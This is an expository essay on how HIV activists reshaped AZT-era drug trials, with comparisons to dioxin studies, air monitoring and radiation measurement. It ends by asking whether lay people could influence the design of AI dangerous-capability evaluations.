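# When lay activists changed how dangerous technologies were tested, and whether non-experts could shape AI dangerous-capability evaluations

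## What gets decided when a dangerous technology is tested?

Governments and companies test technologies that could hurt people, such as drugs, industrial emissions, radioactive materials and, in recent years, AI models. Specialists design nearly all of these tests. Occasionally people with no scientific credentials have changed the design, as HIV activists did with drug trials in the United States. People living beside refineries and volunteers carrying radiation detectors have tried to change tests in their own fields. AI developers test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, which raises the question of whether non-experts should have a say in those tests too. The answer depends on what they would have a say in, because each test involves a number of separate choices.

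### Six decisions

Whoever designs a test has to decide:

1. which harm to look for;
2. on whom or what to run the test, and under which conditions;
3. what to measure;
4. what to compare the measurement with;
5. which result calls for action (the threshold);
6. who sees the result.

Together these decisions make up the test's design. The choice of which harm to test for is the easiest to overlook, because people can run a test carefully and still measure the wrong harm. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2026) warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly built system of outside AI testing could neglect the harms that most affect people.

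One animal study shows how decisions about testing mix facts with values. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. To test whether it caused cancer, they gave rats a daily dose for two years, close to a natural lifespan, and then examined slices of liver under a microscope for tumours. They compared rats on three doses, with 50 females at each, to rats that received none. They counted a difference in tumour rates as real only if the risk of a false alarm was 5% or less. Regulators relied heavily on the results when they set permitted levels of dioxin.

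How many of those rats had liver tumours is a question of fact, but it proved hard to answer. The philosopher Heather Douglas (2000) recounts in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that pathologists read the same slides three times and got different counts each time. The first reading was for the original study, the second was in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the third was in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The seven pathologists in 1990 could not agree, so they voted, and four votes were enough to settle a slide.

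A pathologist can judge far better than a lay person whether a growth is cancerous. But doubtful growths still have to be classified one way or the other, and the two possible mistakes fall on different people. If the pathologist wrongly counts them as harmless, dioxin looks safer than it is and the public carries the risk. If the pathologist wrongly counts them as cancer, industry pays for unnecessary controls. Expertise in pathology doesn't settle which mistake is worse. Hiding from the pathologists which rats had received dioxin would normally ease the problem, but here the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so the pathologists could tell the groups apart from the slides. After the 1990 reading of the slides, the state of Maine relaxed its dioxin rule.

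The same trade-off applies to the 5% rule. A stricter rule yields fewer false positives (alarms about a harmless dose) and more false negatives (a harmful dose that passes). A laxer rule does the reverse. Only a better test, such as one with more animals, reduces both errors at once, but even a two-year study of just 200 rats costs roughly $3 million, according to Douglas. With 50 rats at each dose, a dose that gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred would escape notice, though the same rate across a population of millions would mean tens of thousands of cases. So when the rats on the lowest dose showed no significant rise in tumours, one could conclude either that the dose was safe or that the study was too small to tell. Countries that assumed a safe dose exists set permitted levels about 100 times higher than countries, such as the United States, that assumed none does.

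Some philosophers think scientists should estimate the risk as accurately as possible and leave the weighing of consequences to whoever uses the estimate. Douglas replies that scientists have to make many of the judgements before they have an estimate to hand over. By the time an official receives a tumour count, the scientists have already classified the doubtful slides, and the official can't tell from the count how they did it. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) take Douglas's side in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* and argue that inquiry involves some trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. Part of the disagreement is practical. Scientists could leave more of the weighing to the official by reporting the doubtful slides separately, but they would still have to decide which slides were doubtful and how large a study to run.

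Pathologists therefore have no special authority on how much risk the public should bear for cheaper paper. People who live with the risk have an obvious claim to be heard on that question, although lay people still have no standing to reclassify a slide.

### Four kinds of test

A **randomised controlled trial** tests a drug by assigning patients at random to a group that receives it or to a control group that receives something else, such as a placebo (a dummy treatment), the usual care or a different dose. According to ICH's *General Considerations for Clinical Studies* (2021), an international guideline for drug trials, the control group makes it possible to separate the drug's effect from changes caused by the natural course of the disease, other care and people's expectations. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, and blinding, which means concealing who received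 what, limits bias after that. The designers also decide who may enrol. A narrow group can make an effect easier to detect, but a broad one is more like the patients who will eventually take the drug. They also choose an endpoint, the outcome by which they will judge success. Death and serious illness are the plainest endpoints, but they can take years to accumulate, so designers sometimes use a surrogate marker, a laboratory measure that stands in for the outcome that matters, such as a count of immune cells in place of survival. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains a standard 30-item checklist of what investigators should report, which includes how they assessed harms and whether patients or the public had any part in the design.

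**Ambient air monitoring** is the long-term, systematic measurement of pollutants in outdoor air. EPA's *Managing Air Quality* notes that the right place for a monitoring station depends on its purpose. Most stations are in population centres, some near a school or a particular source of emissions, and others are far from any city to record background levels. A station that tracks what most of a city breathes may reveal little about the air in a fenceline community, where people live right beside an industrial plant. Results also depend on the period over which measurements are averaged. eCFR's *National Primary and Secondary Ambient Air Quality Standards*, the online text of the US federal rules, limits PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, to 150 micrograms per cubic metre averaged over 24 hours. If dust from a plant raises the level to 2,000 for one hour and it stays at 20 for the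 other 23, the daily average is just over 100 and the day meets the limit. A shorter averaging period would catch the spike, and the rules do set a one-hour limit for carbon monoxide, alongside an eight-hour one. The health limits themselves also depend on judgement, since the rules define them as the levels that the head of the EPA "judges" necessary to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety.

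*How to Measure Radiation and Radioactivity*, a guide from the US public health agency CDC, distinguishes three quantities that people easily confuse. Radioactivity is the amount of radioactive material present, in becquerels, where one becquerel is one atomic decay per second. The dose rate is how much radiation reaches a place in a given time, often in microsieverts per hour. The dose is the total a body absorbs. A Geiger counter is good at finding contamination, but an ionisation chamber measures the dose rate more accurately. The official figure for a person's risk, the effective dose *E*, has to be calculated. Specialists can measure the absorbed dose *D*, the energy deposited per kilogram of tissue. They multiply *D* by a factor for the type of radiation to get the equivalent dose *H* for each organ, then add up the organs, each with a weight *w* for its share of the overall harm: *E*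 = Σ *w* × *H*. Action levels use the effective dose, which is given in sieverts. A guide to radiation units from the EPA (2022) sets the level for sheltering or evacuating at a projected 10 to 50 millisieverts over four days, compared with the roughly 3 millisieverts that the CDC gives as a year's average from natural sources. The top of that range is five times the bottom, so somebody has to choose where in the range to act. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations many countries follow, holds that everyone in the field has to make value judgements about how to balance risks and benefits, in a passage reproduced in its *Quotes from Publications on the System of Radiological Protection*.

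An **AI dangerous-capability evaluation** tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm. The developer Anthropic, in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), uses the term "safety evaluation" for a different test, which measures how prone a model is to cause harm. A capability test normally starts from a threat model, an account of who might cause which harm, by what means and with what resources. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods for testing misuse. Evaluators can run automated tests, such as a set of 322 questions that virologists wrote about practical laboratory know-how. They can use red-teaming, in which experts probe the model for dangerous behaviour. They can also run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help.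 *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines what such a study measures as the incremental change in a user's capacity to cause harm.

An uplift study resembles a drug trial with the model in place of the drug. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a version for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in which non-experts draw up attack plans, some with access to the model and some without, and specialists grade the plans. The threshold is a "material" difference between the groups, meaning one that is statistically significant and also large enough to matter, and statistics alone can't determine how large that is.

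Test conditions matter even more for an AI model than in a drug trial, because a model's performance depends on the equipment around it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), written for third-party evaluators (organisations outside the developer that test its models), calls this equipment the harness, meaning the tools, memory and control software that let a model work through a long task. A poor harness or a small computing budget can hide an ability that a determined attacker would bring out. For that reason, one developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what the model can do. Deciding what to disclose is also harder, because a detailed weapons test might help a criminal, while a published drug-trial protocol rarely would. ISED's *What information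 should AI evaluators share?*, a post on a Canadian government site, asks evaluators to report enough for others to understand and trust the results. OpenAI wants reports to cover the tasks, the harness, the budget and the checks for error, within the limits of security and confidentiality.

### Lay people and levels of influence

A lay person, or non-expert, is someone without formal training or a professional post in the field whose test is at issue, so a nuclear physicist is a lay person in a drug trial. An activist is someone who campaigns to change a decision, usually as part of a group, and may be a lay person or a scientist. A lay expert is a lay person who has learned enough of a field to argue with its specialists on technical points. The idea owes much to the sociologist Steven Epstein, who studied AIDS activists. According to Joubert's summary of Epstein's 1995 article in *The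 Construction of Lay Expertise*, scientific credibility is the capacity to win support for one's claims and to be seen as someone who can speak for science. People usually gain it through credentials, so lay experts need another way. As lay experts learn, they also become less typical of the people they speak for, which complicates any claim to represent them.

Lay people can influence a test at three levels. They can supply data that the designers had not planned to collect, such as an air sample from their own street. They can change the method, which here means the choice of harm, subjects and conditions, measurement, comparison and disclosure. Or they can set the threshold, the result that calls for action. A seat on a committee counts as influence only if it changes a decision. Taking part as a subject does not count. The uplift studies described above need non-experts as participants,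 but somebody else decides what data they produce and how.

Each level requires different knowledge. A volunteer can collect good data by learning to follow a consistent procedure with a sound instrument. Changing the method usually takes a lay expert or an ally with training. Setting a threshold is largely a value judgment, but whoever sets it needs to know how often the test misses real harm. A choice at one level can also undo influence at another. For example, residents who won a stricter dust limit would gain little if the only monitor stood upwind of the plant.

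Drug regulators have already written some of this into their rules. ICH recommends consulting patients while a trial is being designed, and gives the endpoints, study population, study length and comparison treatment as examples of what they might help decide. These are all choices about method. The examples don't include how strong the evidence must be before a drug counts as effective.

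## How did HIV activists change the design of drug trials?

AIDS is the late stage of infection with HIV, a virus that gradually destroys the immune system. Doctors in the United States first reported AIDS in 1981, and for several years they had no drug that acted on the virus itself. Azidothymidine, or AZT, was the first to show promise. The trial that established its benefit also started an argument about how researchers should test drugs on people who are dying.

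### The placebo arm

Margaret Fischl and other researchers enrolled 282 patients. Some had already had Pneumocystis pneumonia, the deadliest of the infections that follow when the immune system fails, and the rest had a serious illness just short of AIDS. *The efficacy of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (1987) reports that the researchers randomly assigned 145 patients to AZT and 137 to a placebo, to be taken every four hours for 24 weeks. In September 1986 a board periodically reviewing the results stopped the trial early because 19 patients on the placebo had died, compared with one on AZT. Only 27 patients had completed the 24 weeks. The following March the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses drugs in the US, approved AZT, although it was so toxic that 21% of the patients who took it in the trial had needed blood transfusions.

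In *Impure Science*, a history of AIDS research in the US, Epstein (1996) notes that the trial could succeed only if enough patients died, since researchers had to show that people on the placebo did worse. The researchers also barred participants from taking other medicines, which might have made the comparison less reliable. Mathilde Krim, a cancer researcher who co-chaired a foundation for AIDS research, called the trial an insult to morality. She argued that researchers could compare patients on a new drug with the medical records of similar patients from earlier years.

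Douglas Richman, one of the AZT researchers, defended the use of placebos on two grounds. Doctors had believed in several earlier antiviral treatments until trials showed that the drugs did more harm than a placebo. And AZT made no difference to patients' infections for the first six weeks, so without a control group doctors would probably have concluded that it was toxic and useless. Bruce Burlington of the FDA pointed out a weakness in Krim's alternative. Care for AIDS patients was improving quickly, so current patients might live longer than those treated in earlier years even if a new drug did nothing.

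These are good reasons for a control group, but the benefit goes to future patients. Ethicists accept random assignment only while researchers are uncertain which treatment is better, a condition they call equipoise. The AZT researchers had seen only a short, uncontrolled study of the drug, so they could honestly say they were uncertain. A patient who expected to die within a few years might be just as uncertain and still much prefer the drug to a placebo. Pharmacies didn't sell AZT, so joining the trial was the main way to get it.

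Some patients therefore tried to find out which pills they had been given, or to get AZT regardless. In Miami they opened the capsules and tasted the contents, because AZT was bitter and the placebo sweet. After the manufacturer, Burroughs Wellcome, told its chemists to make the placebo bitter as well, patients in Miami and San Francisco reportedly took their pills to local chemists for analysis. Others pooled their pills so that everyone would get some AZT. Researchers said their blood tests found few people on the placebo who had obtained the drug, but even modest sharing makes a drug's effect harder to detect. If a fifth of a placebo group secretly takes the drug, the expected difference between the groups shrinks by a fifth. The number of patients a trial needs grows with the inverse square of that difference, so researchers would need about 1/0.8², or 1.6 times, as many.

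Once AZT was the standard treatment for advanced AIDS, researchers could no longer ethically give those patients a placebo alone, so they had to compare new antiviral drugs with AZT. Healthier people with HIV still had no approved treatment, and the dispute over placebos shifted to trials in that group. *Zidovudine in asymptomatic human immunodeficiency virus infection* (1990) describes a trial of AZT, also called zidovudine, in which researchers assigned 428 people without symptoms to a placebo and had planned to follow them for several years. Doctors were appalled to learn that their patients in such trials could not take aerosolised pentamidine, an inhaled drug that some already used to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia. Gay newspapers wrote of "death by placebo". Thomas Chalmers of the Harvard School of Public Health replied that people without symptoms might never develop AIDS, and that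 a toxic drug might only make them sicker. His point about AZT was fair, but it did little to persuade participants who were going to their friends' funerals.

### Fastidious and pragmatic trials

Patients also objected to the rules on who could enter a trial. Terry Sutton, a San Francisco activist, was going blind from cytomegalovirus retinitis, an eye infection common in people with AIDS. He wanted to join a trial of a drug for it, but the investigators, worried about statistical bias, excluded anyone who had already taken another drug for the condition, as he had. Epstein's 1995 article reports that Sutton told a gay newspaper in 1989, shortly before he died, that the idea of clean data terrified him because it punished people who tried to treat their illness early. "You only get to be a pure subject once," he said, and his roommate had decided to put off treatment to stay eligible for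 the best trial when it came along.

Alvan Feinstein, a professor of medicine at Yale, described the underlying disagreement in 1983. Researchers with what he called a "fastidious" outlook want uniform patients and as little ambiguity as possible, so they can be confident the drug caused any difference they see. Those with a "pragmatic" outlook want patients like the ones doctors treat, who have mixed histories and take other medicines, so the answer will hold in ordinary practice. The distinction later reached activists through John James, a former computer programmer who edited the newsletter *AIDS Treatment News*.

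Paul Volberding, who led the trial in people without symptoms, presented the choice as a trade-off between an efficient trial and a widely applicable result. But random assignment, not uniformity, makes the comparison fair. If a third of the participants also take an antibiotic, roughly a third of each group will be taking it, so the antibiotic can't by itself produce a consistent difference between the groups. It might still interact with the new drug, but doctors need to know about any interaction because patients outside the trial will be taking both.

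Strict rules in AIDS research also tended to defeat their own purpose. At one New York site, investigators screened 150 people for a trial of ddI, an antiviral drug related to AZT, and found three who were eligible. Martin Delaney, who ran a San Francisco group called Project Inform, told a meeting of infectious-disease specialists in 1988 that patients were lying and even paying bribes to get into trials. He said that once enrolled, they secretly took other drugs or dropped out when they learned they were on the placebo. Delaney was campaigning for wider access to drugs, so he had reason to stress such stories, and researchers thought the problem was smaller than he did. But they depended on patients to report honestly what else they were taking, and the rules gave patients a reason not to. Michelle Roland, another San Francisco activist, said that research on patients would be "muddy" in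 any case, and that investigators could only choose whether to know where the problems were.

### Entry rules and other medicines

Much of the pressure to loosen these rules came from ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, which the playwright Larry Kramer and others started in New York in early 1987. Its members were not representative of people with AIDS. In a survey of 413 of them in New York, 80% were men, 78% were white and 35% had done some postgraduate study, and most of the membership did not have HIV. In October 1988 more than 1,000 protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters, some lying on the ground under mock tombstones. The organisers had given them a handbook on drug approval so that ordinary marchers could explain their demands, according to WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters*. They wanted faster access to drugs that had passed the first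 safety tests, trials open to everyone the epidemic affected, an end to double-blind placebo trials, and freedom for participants to take medicines that prevented infections.

The Treatment and Data Committee of ACT UP's New York chapter did the detailed work. Its members included Mark Harrington, who was writing film scripts when he joined ACT UP; Jim Eigo, who had a background in the arts; and David Barr, a lawyer. They increasingly turned their attention from the FDA to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the federal agency that ran the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, a national network of AIDS trials. Faster approval would achieve little if researchers tested few drugs and tested them badly.

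At an international AIDS conference in Montreal in June 1989, ACT UP handed out a critique of the network's trials with a list of demands, including broader entry requirements. Susan Ellenberg, the network's chief biostatistician at NIAID, got a copy and found herself "scribbling madly in the margins". She thought the activists had misunderstood a good deal, but she found some of their proposals so sensible that she was surprised the network wasn't already following them. She took the document back to a working group of government statisticians and then invited activists to join its meetings.

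David Byar, a statistician at the National Cancer Institute, became the activists' most important scientific ally. He argued that people in a properly randomised trial could take preventive drugs, or even join a second trial, without spoiling the statistics. He also opposed excluding people with abnormal laboratory results, because doctors would later give the drug to such people and needed to know whether they could tolerate it. *Design considerations for AIDS trials* (Byar, Schoenfeld and colleagues, including Ellenberg, 1990), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, rejected the requirement for uniform patients, called for more flexible entry criteria and recommended that patients' organisations help to plan trials. Rebecca Smith of ACT UP co-wrote another paper, *Issues in the design of drug trials for AIDS* (Lefkopoulou, Schoenfeld and Smith), with several of the statisticians.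 It came out of statisticians' meetings held alongside the trials network.

Clinical researchers were reaching similar conclusions. Thomas Merigan, a senior investigator in the network, wrote in the same journal in 1990 that entry criteria should be as broad as scientifically possible and that nobody in a trial should go without treatment for other infections. Robert Levine, a medical ethicist at Yale, came to oppose the standard clauses that excluded whole groups for abnormal laboratory results. He admitted that he had not thought of the problem until Harrington explained it.

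The activists got AIDS researchers to apply what statisticians already believed. Cancer researchers already ran trials with broad entry rules, and Byar said that colleagues greeted his article as old news. He added that if AIDS researchers had known these things, there was plenty of evidence that they weren't using them. The journal articles are good evidence of what leading scientists had accepted by 1990, but they don't show how many investigators rewrote their protocols.

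The activists changed their position on placebos more than the researchers did. Byar persuaded some of them that a short placebo trial could be the quickest way to get an answer patients needed, and by 1991 Eigo, who had once seen no use for placebos, accepted them in such cases. He and Harrington now argued mainly that people would volunteer for a trial with any kind of control group if it compared options they were really unsure about and gave everyone good care. This argument made equipoise depend on patients' uncertainty as well as doctors', and it gave investigators a practical reason to consult patients before choosing a trial's research question.

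### Women and minorities

In 1989 the *Los Angeles Times* obtained figures on who was in the network's trials. Black and Latino people made up 42% of adult AIDS patients in the US but 20% of the participants. People who injected drugs made up 28% of patients and 11% of participants. New York activists later reported that women made up 9.8% of patients and 6.7% of participants, and they thought the 9.8% figure was too low because official statistics missed many women with AIDS.

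Some of the gap had practical causes. Five of the thirteen cities that reported the most cases had no unit in the network, and poor patients had to pay for travel and find childcare. Many doctors regarded drug users as unreliable subjects. Many African Americans distrusted medical research because of the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Until 1986 researchers routinely barred women of childbearing age from trials, for fear of harming a fetus or being sued. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), NIAID's parent body, then changed its rules, but many investigators went on excluding women, and the FDA still kept them out of the earliest trials of new drugs.

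The Women's Caucus of ACT UP in New York found that these exclusions reinforced each other. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had based its definition of AIDS largely on the illnesses of gay men, so a woman dying of HIV-related pelvic disease might not officially have AIDS and might not qualify for disability benefits. The agency said it couldn't change the definition without data linking such illnesses to HIV. Trials might have supplied the data, but researchers kept most women out and didn't give pelvic examinations to those they let in. The caucus staged a sit-in at the office of Daniel Hoth, who ran the trials network, and won a national conference on women and HIV in December 1990. Women activists eventually got the definition of AIDS changed too.

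Some statisticians supported the activists because they worried that results from a narrow group might not apply to anyone else. But Ellen Cooper, who headed the FDA's antiviral division, pointed out that patients differ in many ways and that nobody had shown in advance that sex or race would affect how well a drug worked. Researchers could also easily mishandle the question. A 1991 government study of AZT appeared to find that the drug worked less well in minority patients, but it had too few black or Latino participants to analyse separately, so the investigators had combined them into one group. If two groups are equal in size, a trial needs about four times as many people to detect a difference in effect between them as to detect an average effect of the same size. Admitting more women and minorities therefore made trials fairer, but finding out whether a drug worked differently in them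 required many more participants.

In 1993 the FDA issued a guideline, for all drugs, in which it lifted its restriction on women of childbearing age in early trials and asked companies to analyse their results by sex. It did not require companies to include women in every trial. AIDS activists were only partly responsible for the change, because women in Congress had been attacking the exclusion of women from studies in other fields. Their examples included a study of aspirin and heart attacks that enrolled 22,000 doctors, all men.

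### Trials in doctors' surgeries

Some patients and doctors stopped waiting for the official network and ran trials themselves. In San Francisco, physicians who treated many AIDS patients had formed the County Community Consortium in 1985. Led by Donald Abrams of the University of California, it gradually took up research. In New York, people with AIDS and sympathetic doctors opened the Community Research Initiative in May 1987. People with HIV helped to choose which drugs it studied and set its policy on placebos. Both groups worked through the participants' own doctors, which suited simple trials but not ones that required elaborate laboratory tests.

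They proved themselves by testing aerosolised pentamidine. Researchers in the federal programme rated a trial of the drug a high priority in early 1987 but didn't recruit their first patients until June 1988. In the meantime Michael Callen, a patient activist on the New York group's board, went with others to ask Anthony Fauci, the director of NIAID, to issue guidelines recommending the drug. Fauci refused because there were no data showing that it worked. Callen went back to New York and told his colleagues that they would have to test it themselves.

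NIAID had also declined to pay for the San Francisco group's trial, which went ahead with money from the manufacturer and the University of California. The doctors compared three doses of pentamidine and used no placebo, so every participant received the drug. If patients on a higher dose caught pneumonia less often, that would be evidence that the drug worked. FDA staff visited the New York group's offices to check its methods and paperwork. In 1989 the agency approved the treatment based on the two groups' data, the first time it had approved a drug solely on evidence from community-based research.

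This change gave people with AIDS the most direct control, since they helped choose both the question and the comparison. But they worked with physicians and followed the rules of evidence that the FDA already applied. Bernard Bihari, a doctor on the New York group's board, said the group had established its credibility by "doing good science."

### The parallel track

Most people with AIDS were not in any trial. Some lived too far from a research centre and others did not qualify. Activists wanted them to have promising drugs while the trials were still running. Cooper argued against this at the FDA. She said that if patients could get an experimental drug freely, few would join a trial of it, and everyone would wait longer to learn whether it worked. She thought the benefit to future patients had to come first.

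Delaney replied that making people join trials to get a drug was immoral and produced bad data, because the people it brought in were the most likely to cheat. He argued that if patients could get the drug elsewhere, those who still volunteered would have better reasons to follow the rules. The Treatment and Data Committee turned this idea into a scheme it called the parallel track, written mainly by Eigo. Once a drug had passed the first safety tests, the company would supply it free to patients who could not or would not join the main trial.

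Fauci had heard Delaney make the argument in 1988, and he met Kramer at the Montreal conference in 1989. That June he astonished officials in Washington by announcing his support, saying it was unnecessary "to hold a gun to their heads" to get people into trials. The first candidate was ddI, made by Bristol-Myers. Hoffmann-La Roche later supplied a related drug, ddC, to more than 3,000 patients on similar terms. The scheme depended on companies' willingness to give away a product they hoped to sell. The San Francisco activists soon wanted a more dependable arrangement and pressed for early licensing based on surrogate markers.

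The parallel track gave people who wanted only the drug a way to get it outside the trial. This changed who was in the trial and why, but not its measurements or its comparison. Cooper and Delaney had predicted opposite responses from volunteers, and neither had much evidence when Fauci made his decision.

### How the activists came to be believed

In his 1995 article, Epstein identifies four tactics that activists without credentials used to make researchers take them seriously. They began by learning the science. Harrington spent one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. Activists often started from a single trial protocol and worked backwards to the biology behind it. Brenda Lein, a San Francisco activist, read a foot-high stack of papers about ten times before it made sense to her. They had some expert help, including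 from Iris Long, who had worked for twenty years as a pharmaceutical chemist and taught many of the New York members. Richman recalled that Harrington's first talk to the trials network was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but Richman later considered him a sophisticated contributor.

They also presented themselves as the voice of people with AIDS, a claim that was easier to attack. Abrams, who was gay himself, asked what right the activists had to speak for the gay community. Roland later said that she had never represented people with AIDS, only activists. But patients listened to the activists, whether or not anyone had chosen them, and that was what mattered to researchers.

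Activists combined ethical arguments with arguments about method, so opponents had to answer both. The clearest example is their case for admitting women and minorities to trials. They argued that it was unfair to deny some groups a chance at a new drug, and that it was poor science to test a drug on one kind of patient and then give it to every kind.

Finally, activists took sides in disputes that specialists were already having. When they pressed for pragmatic trials, they could quote Feinstein and Levine, and Byar supported them in meetings. Investigators could not dismiss the demand as ignorance because government statisticians were making it too. This tactic also limited what activists could win. They did best where respected scientists already agreed with them, and their demand to abolish placebo trials, which few of those scientists supported, failed.

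Activists used protest and personal contact as well as argument. In May 1990, 1,000 demonstrators gathered on the NIH campus and occupied Hoth's office, and police arrested 82 of them. Kramer had called Fauci an incompetent idiot in print, but before the protest Peter Staley, another New York activist, proposed having dinner with Fauci to warn him about it. Activists also found unlikely allies in the *Wall Street Journal* and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, which wanted to weaken the FDA for their own reasons.

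Activists could also influence how many people volunteered for trials. A trial fails if too few people join or too many break its rules, and Volberding said that many elegant trials had failed for lack of participants. Patients got much of their information from activist newsletters and public meetings, and Smith produced a booklet with a checklist of questions for anyone deciding whether to enter a trial. Activists could tell investigators in advance which designs patients would refuse, and their own opinion of a trial influenced whether patients refused it. Few other groups of patients could have had this much influence. Gay men in large cities already had their own newspapers, organisations and doctors. Contaminated blood products had also infected thousands of Americans with haemophilia, but the condition affects about one person in 10,000, and those who have it rarely meet one another.

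The same activists used persuasion and pressure in the same months, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. In *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career* (Lederman and Greenspan, 2024), Fauci says the activists attacked him until he paid attention, and that once he set aside the theatrics, he found that what they said made perfect sense. His account flatters him and was given more than thirty years later, but it fits the experience of the Women's Caucus, which had to occupy an office to get the kind of meeting that the men of the Treatment and Data Committee held routinely.

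### Seats, votes and a split

The activists next wanted places on the committees that decided which trials the network would run. Many investigators resisted. One asked Hoth how they could have a serious scientific discussion with someone in the room who believed in a worthless drug. After Treatment and Data members walked uninvited into a meeting in late 1989, officials offered an advisory body, the Community Constituency Group, which would meet the network's scientists once a quarter. The activists refused to settle for an advisory role, and after another year of campaigning, Fauci opened all the network's meetings and gave each of the group's 22 members a seat on one of its committees, including the executive committee. In return, he wanted the activists to tone down their rhetoric.

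By the mid-1990s activists were full voting members of the NIH committees that oversaw AIDS drug development, and they had representatives at FDA meetings on whether to approve AIDS drugs. Others sat on hospital ethics boards and on panels set up by drug companies. Epstein says the activists' votes helped determine which studies received money. Fauci's motive was partly practical, because he wanted to know which trials patients would accept.

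Officials had asked that the Community Constituency Group include women, drug users, people with haemophilia and members of racial minorities. Some of the new members had never seen a clinical trial, while experienced members such as Harrington and Delaney could by then discuss the biology of the virus with specialists. The experienced activists told the newcomers to catch up. Many newcomers cared more about who would pay for treatment, which the experienced members thought was outside the network's role. The sociologist Gilbert Elbaz, who studied ACT UP in New York, described the result as a division between "lay expert" and "lay lay" activists. The division followed existing social advantages. Roland remarked that treatment activists resembled the scientists they were fighting, since most were well-educated white men.

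The movement split along these lines. ACT UP in San Francisco broke up into two groups after a series of protests there in June 1990. In New York, some women proposed that activists hold no face-to-face meetings with government officials for six months. Harrington could not understand why anyone would give up access to officials so soon after winning it. The core of the Treatment and Data Committee left soon afterwards to form a smaller, more exclusive organisation, the Treatment Action Group, which by 1992 was reviewing all of the NIH's AIDS research. Activists who stayed outside had less and less say in what the experts asked for on their behalf. When Jason Heyman, a San Francisco activist, tried to raise alternative treatments at a meeting of the Community Constituency Group, a prominent East Coast activist told him to leave the room.

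The lay experts' opinions about trials changed too. A review of Epstein's book, Times Higher Education's *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials* (1997), observes that as activists learned more, they became more effective and more likely to adopt conventional standards of rigour. As hopes of a quick cure faded and doctors kept disagreeing about how much the existing drugs helped, several leading activists, especially in New York, moved back towards fastidious trials. Others in the movement accused them of falling for the prestige of science. Those who had changed their minds said they wanted hard data because patients were still choosing between drugs without knowing which worked.

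## Did the changes make drug testing better or weaker?

Looser entry rules did little harm to AIDS trials, because random assignment still kept the comparison fair. But in the early 1990s activists also pressed for a change that lowered the standard of proof. They wanted the FDA to license AIDS drugs based on a blood test, before anyone knew whether the drugs helped people live longer.

### How a marker can mislead

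The test counts CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. Healthy adults usually have between 500 and 1,500 per cubic millimetre of blood, and people with fewer than 200 are at high risk of the infections that define AIDS. By using the count as a surrogate marker, researchers could get a trial result within weeks instead of years.

Everyone agreed that a low count meant a poor outlook. But according to Epstein, Ellenberg, the NIAID statistician, warned that a marker can predict how a disease will progress without showing how a drug affects the disease. A drug might raise the count for a few months and then stop working, or it might harm the body in ways the count doesn't reflect.

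Doctors had already made this mistake with heart patients. People with certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. Researchers then ran a large trial and found that the drugs greatly increased deaths. David Kessler, then head of the FDA, described both this case and the opposite error in *IOM 25th Anniversary Lecture* (Kessler, 1994). Researchers testing gamma interferon in children with a rare immune disorder expected it to improve two laboratory measures of how blood cells kill bacteria. It had no detectable effect on either, but after a year the treated children clearly had fewer infections. If the researchers had relied on those measures, they would have abandoned a useful drug.

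### The approval of ddI and ddC

In early 1991 AZT was still the only licensed drug that acted on HIV, and many patients could not tolerate it or no longer benefited from it. Delaney told an FDA advisory committee that trials measuring survival were becoming impossible, because few patients would stay on one treatment for two or three years while newer drugs appeared. He had a point, although his own organisation's newsletters and meetings encouraged patients to follow the latest drugs. Anastasios Tsiatis, a Harvard statistician, had reanalysed the original AZT trial and found that patients whose CD4 counts rose on the drug did better, but that the rise explained only part of AZT's benefit. The committee unanimously accepted CD4 counts as evidence for drugs of AZT's type.

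The committee considered ddI that July, while a trial was still running. Harrington reports in *Access versus Answers* (1996) that cell counts kept falling in patients who stayed on AZT, while patients who switched to ddI gained about 15 cells in eight weeks. The committee voted five to two to recommend approval. The FDA approved ddI in October on condition that the company submit the trial's final results. Six months later, those results showed that switching to ddI helped patients modestly.

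The evidence for ddC was weaker. Its reputation came largely from a study that spread 56 patients across six dose combinations of AZT and ddC, with no control group. Cell counts rose by about 120 in patients on the higher doses, and thousands of people began buying home-made ddC from "buyers' clubs". The FDA analysed some of these pills and found that they contained anything from none of the drug to ten times the recommended dose.

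Harrington was the community representative when the advisory committee considered ddC in April 1992. In *Ten Texts on Saquinavir* (2001), he recalls that he had seen no evidence that the drug was safe and effective. After a long debate with other activists the night before, he decided that his job was to represent the community, and he voted to approve ddC for use with AZT. His vote gave the FDA evidence of what patients wanted, which the underground trade had already made plain, but not of whether ddC worked. The committee recommended the combination by eight votes to three, and the FDA approved it in June.

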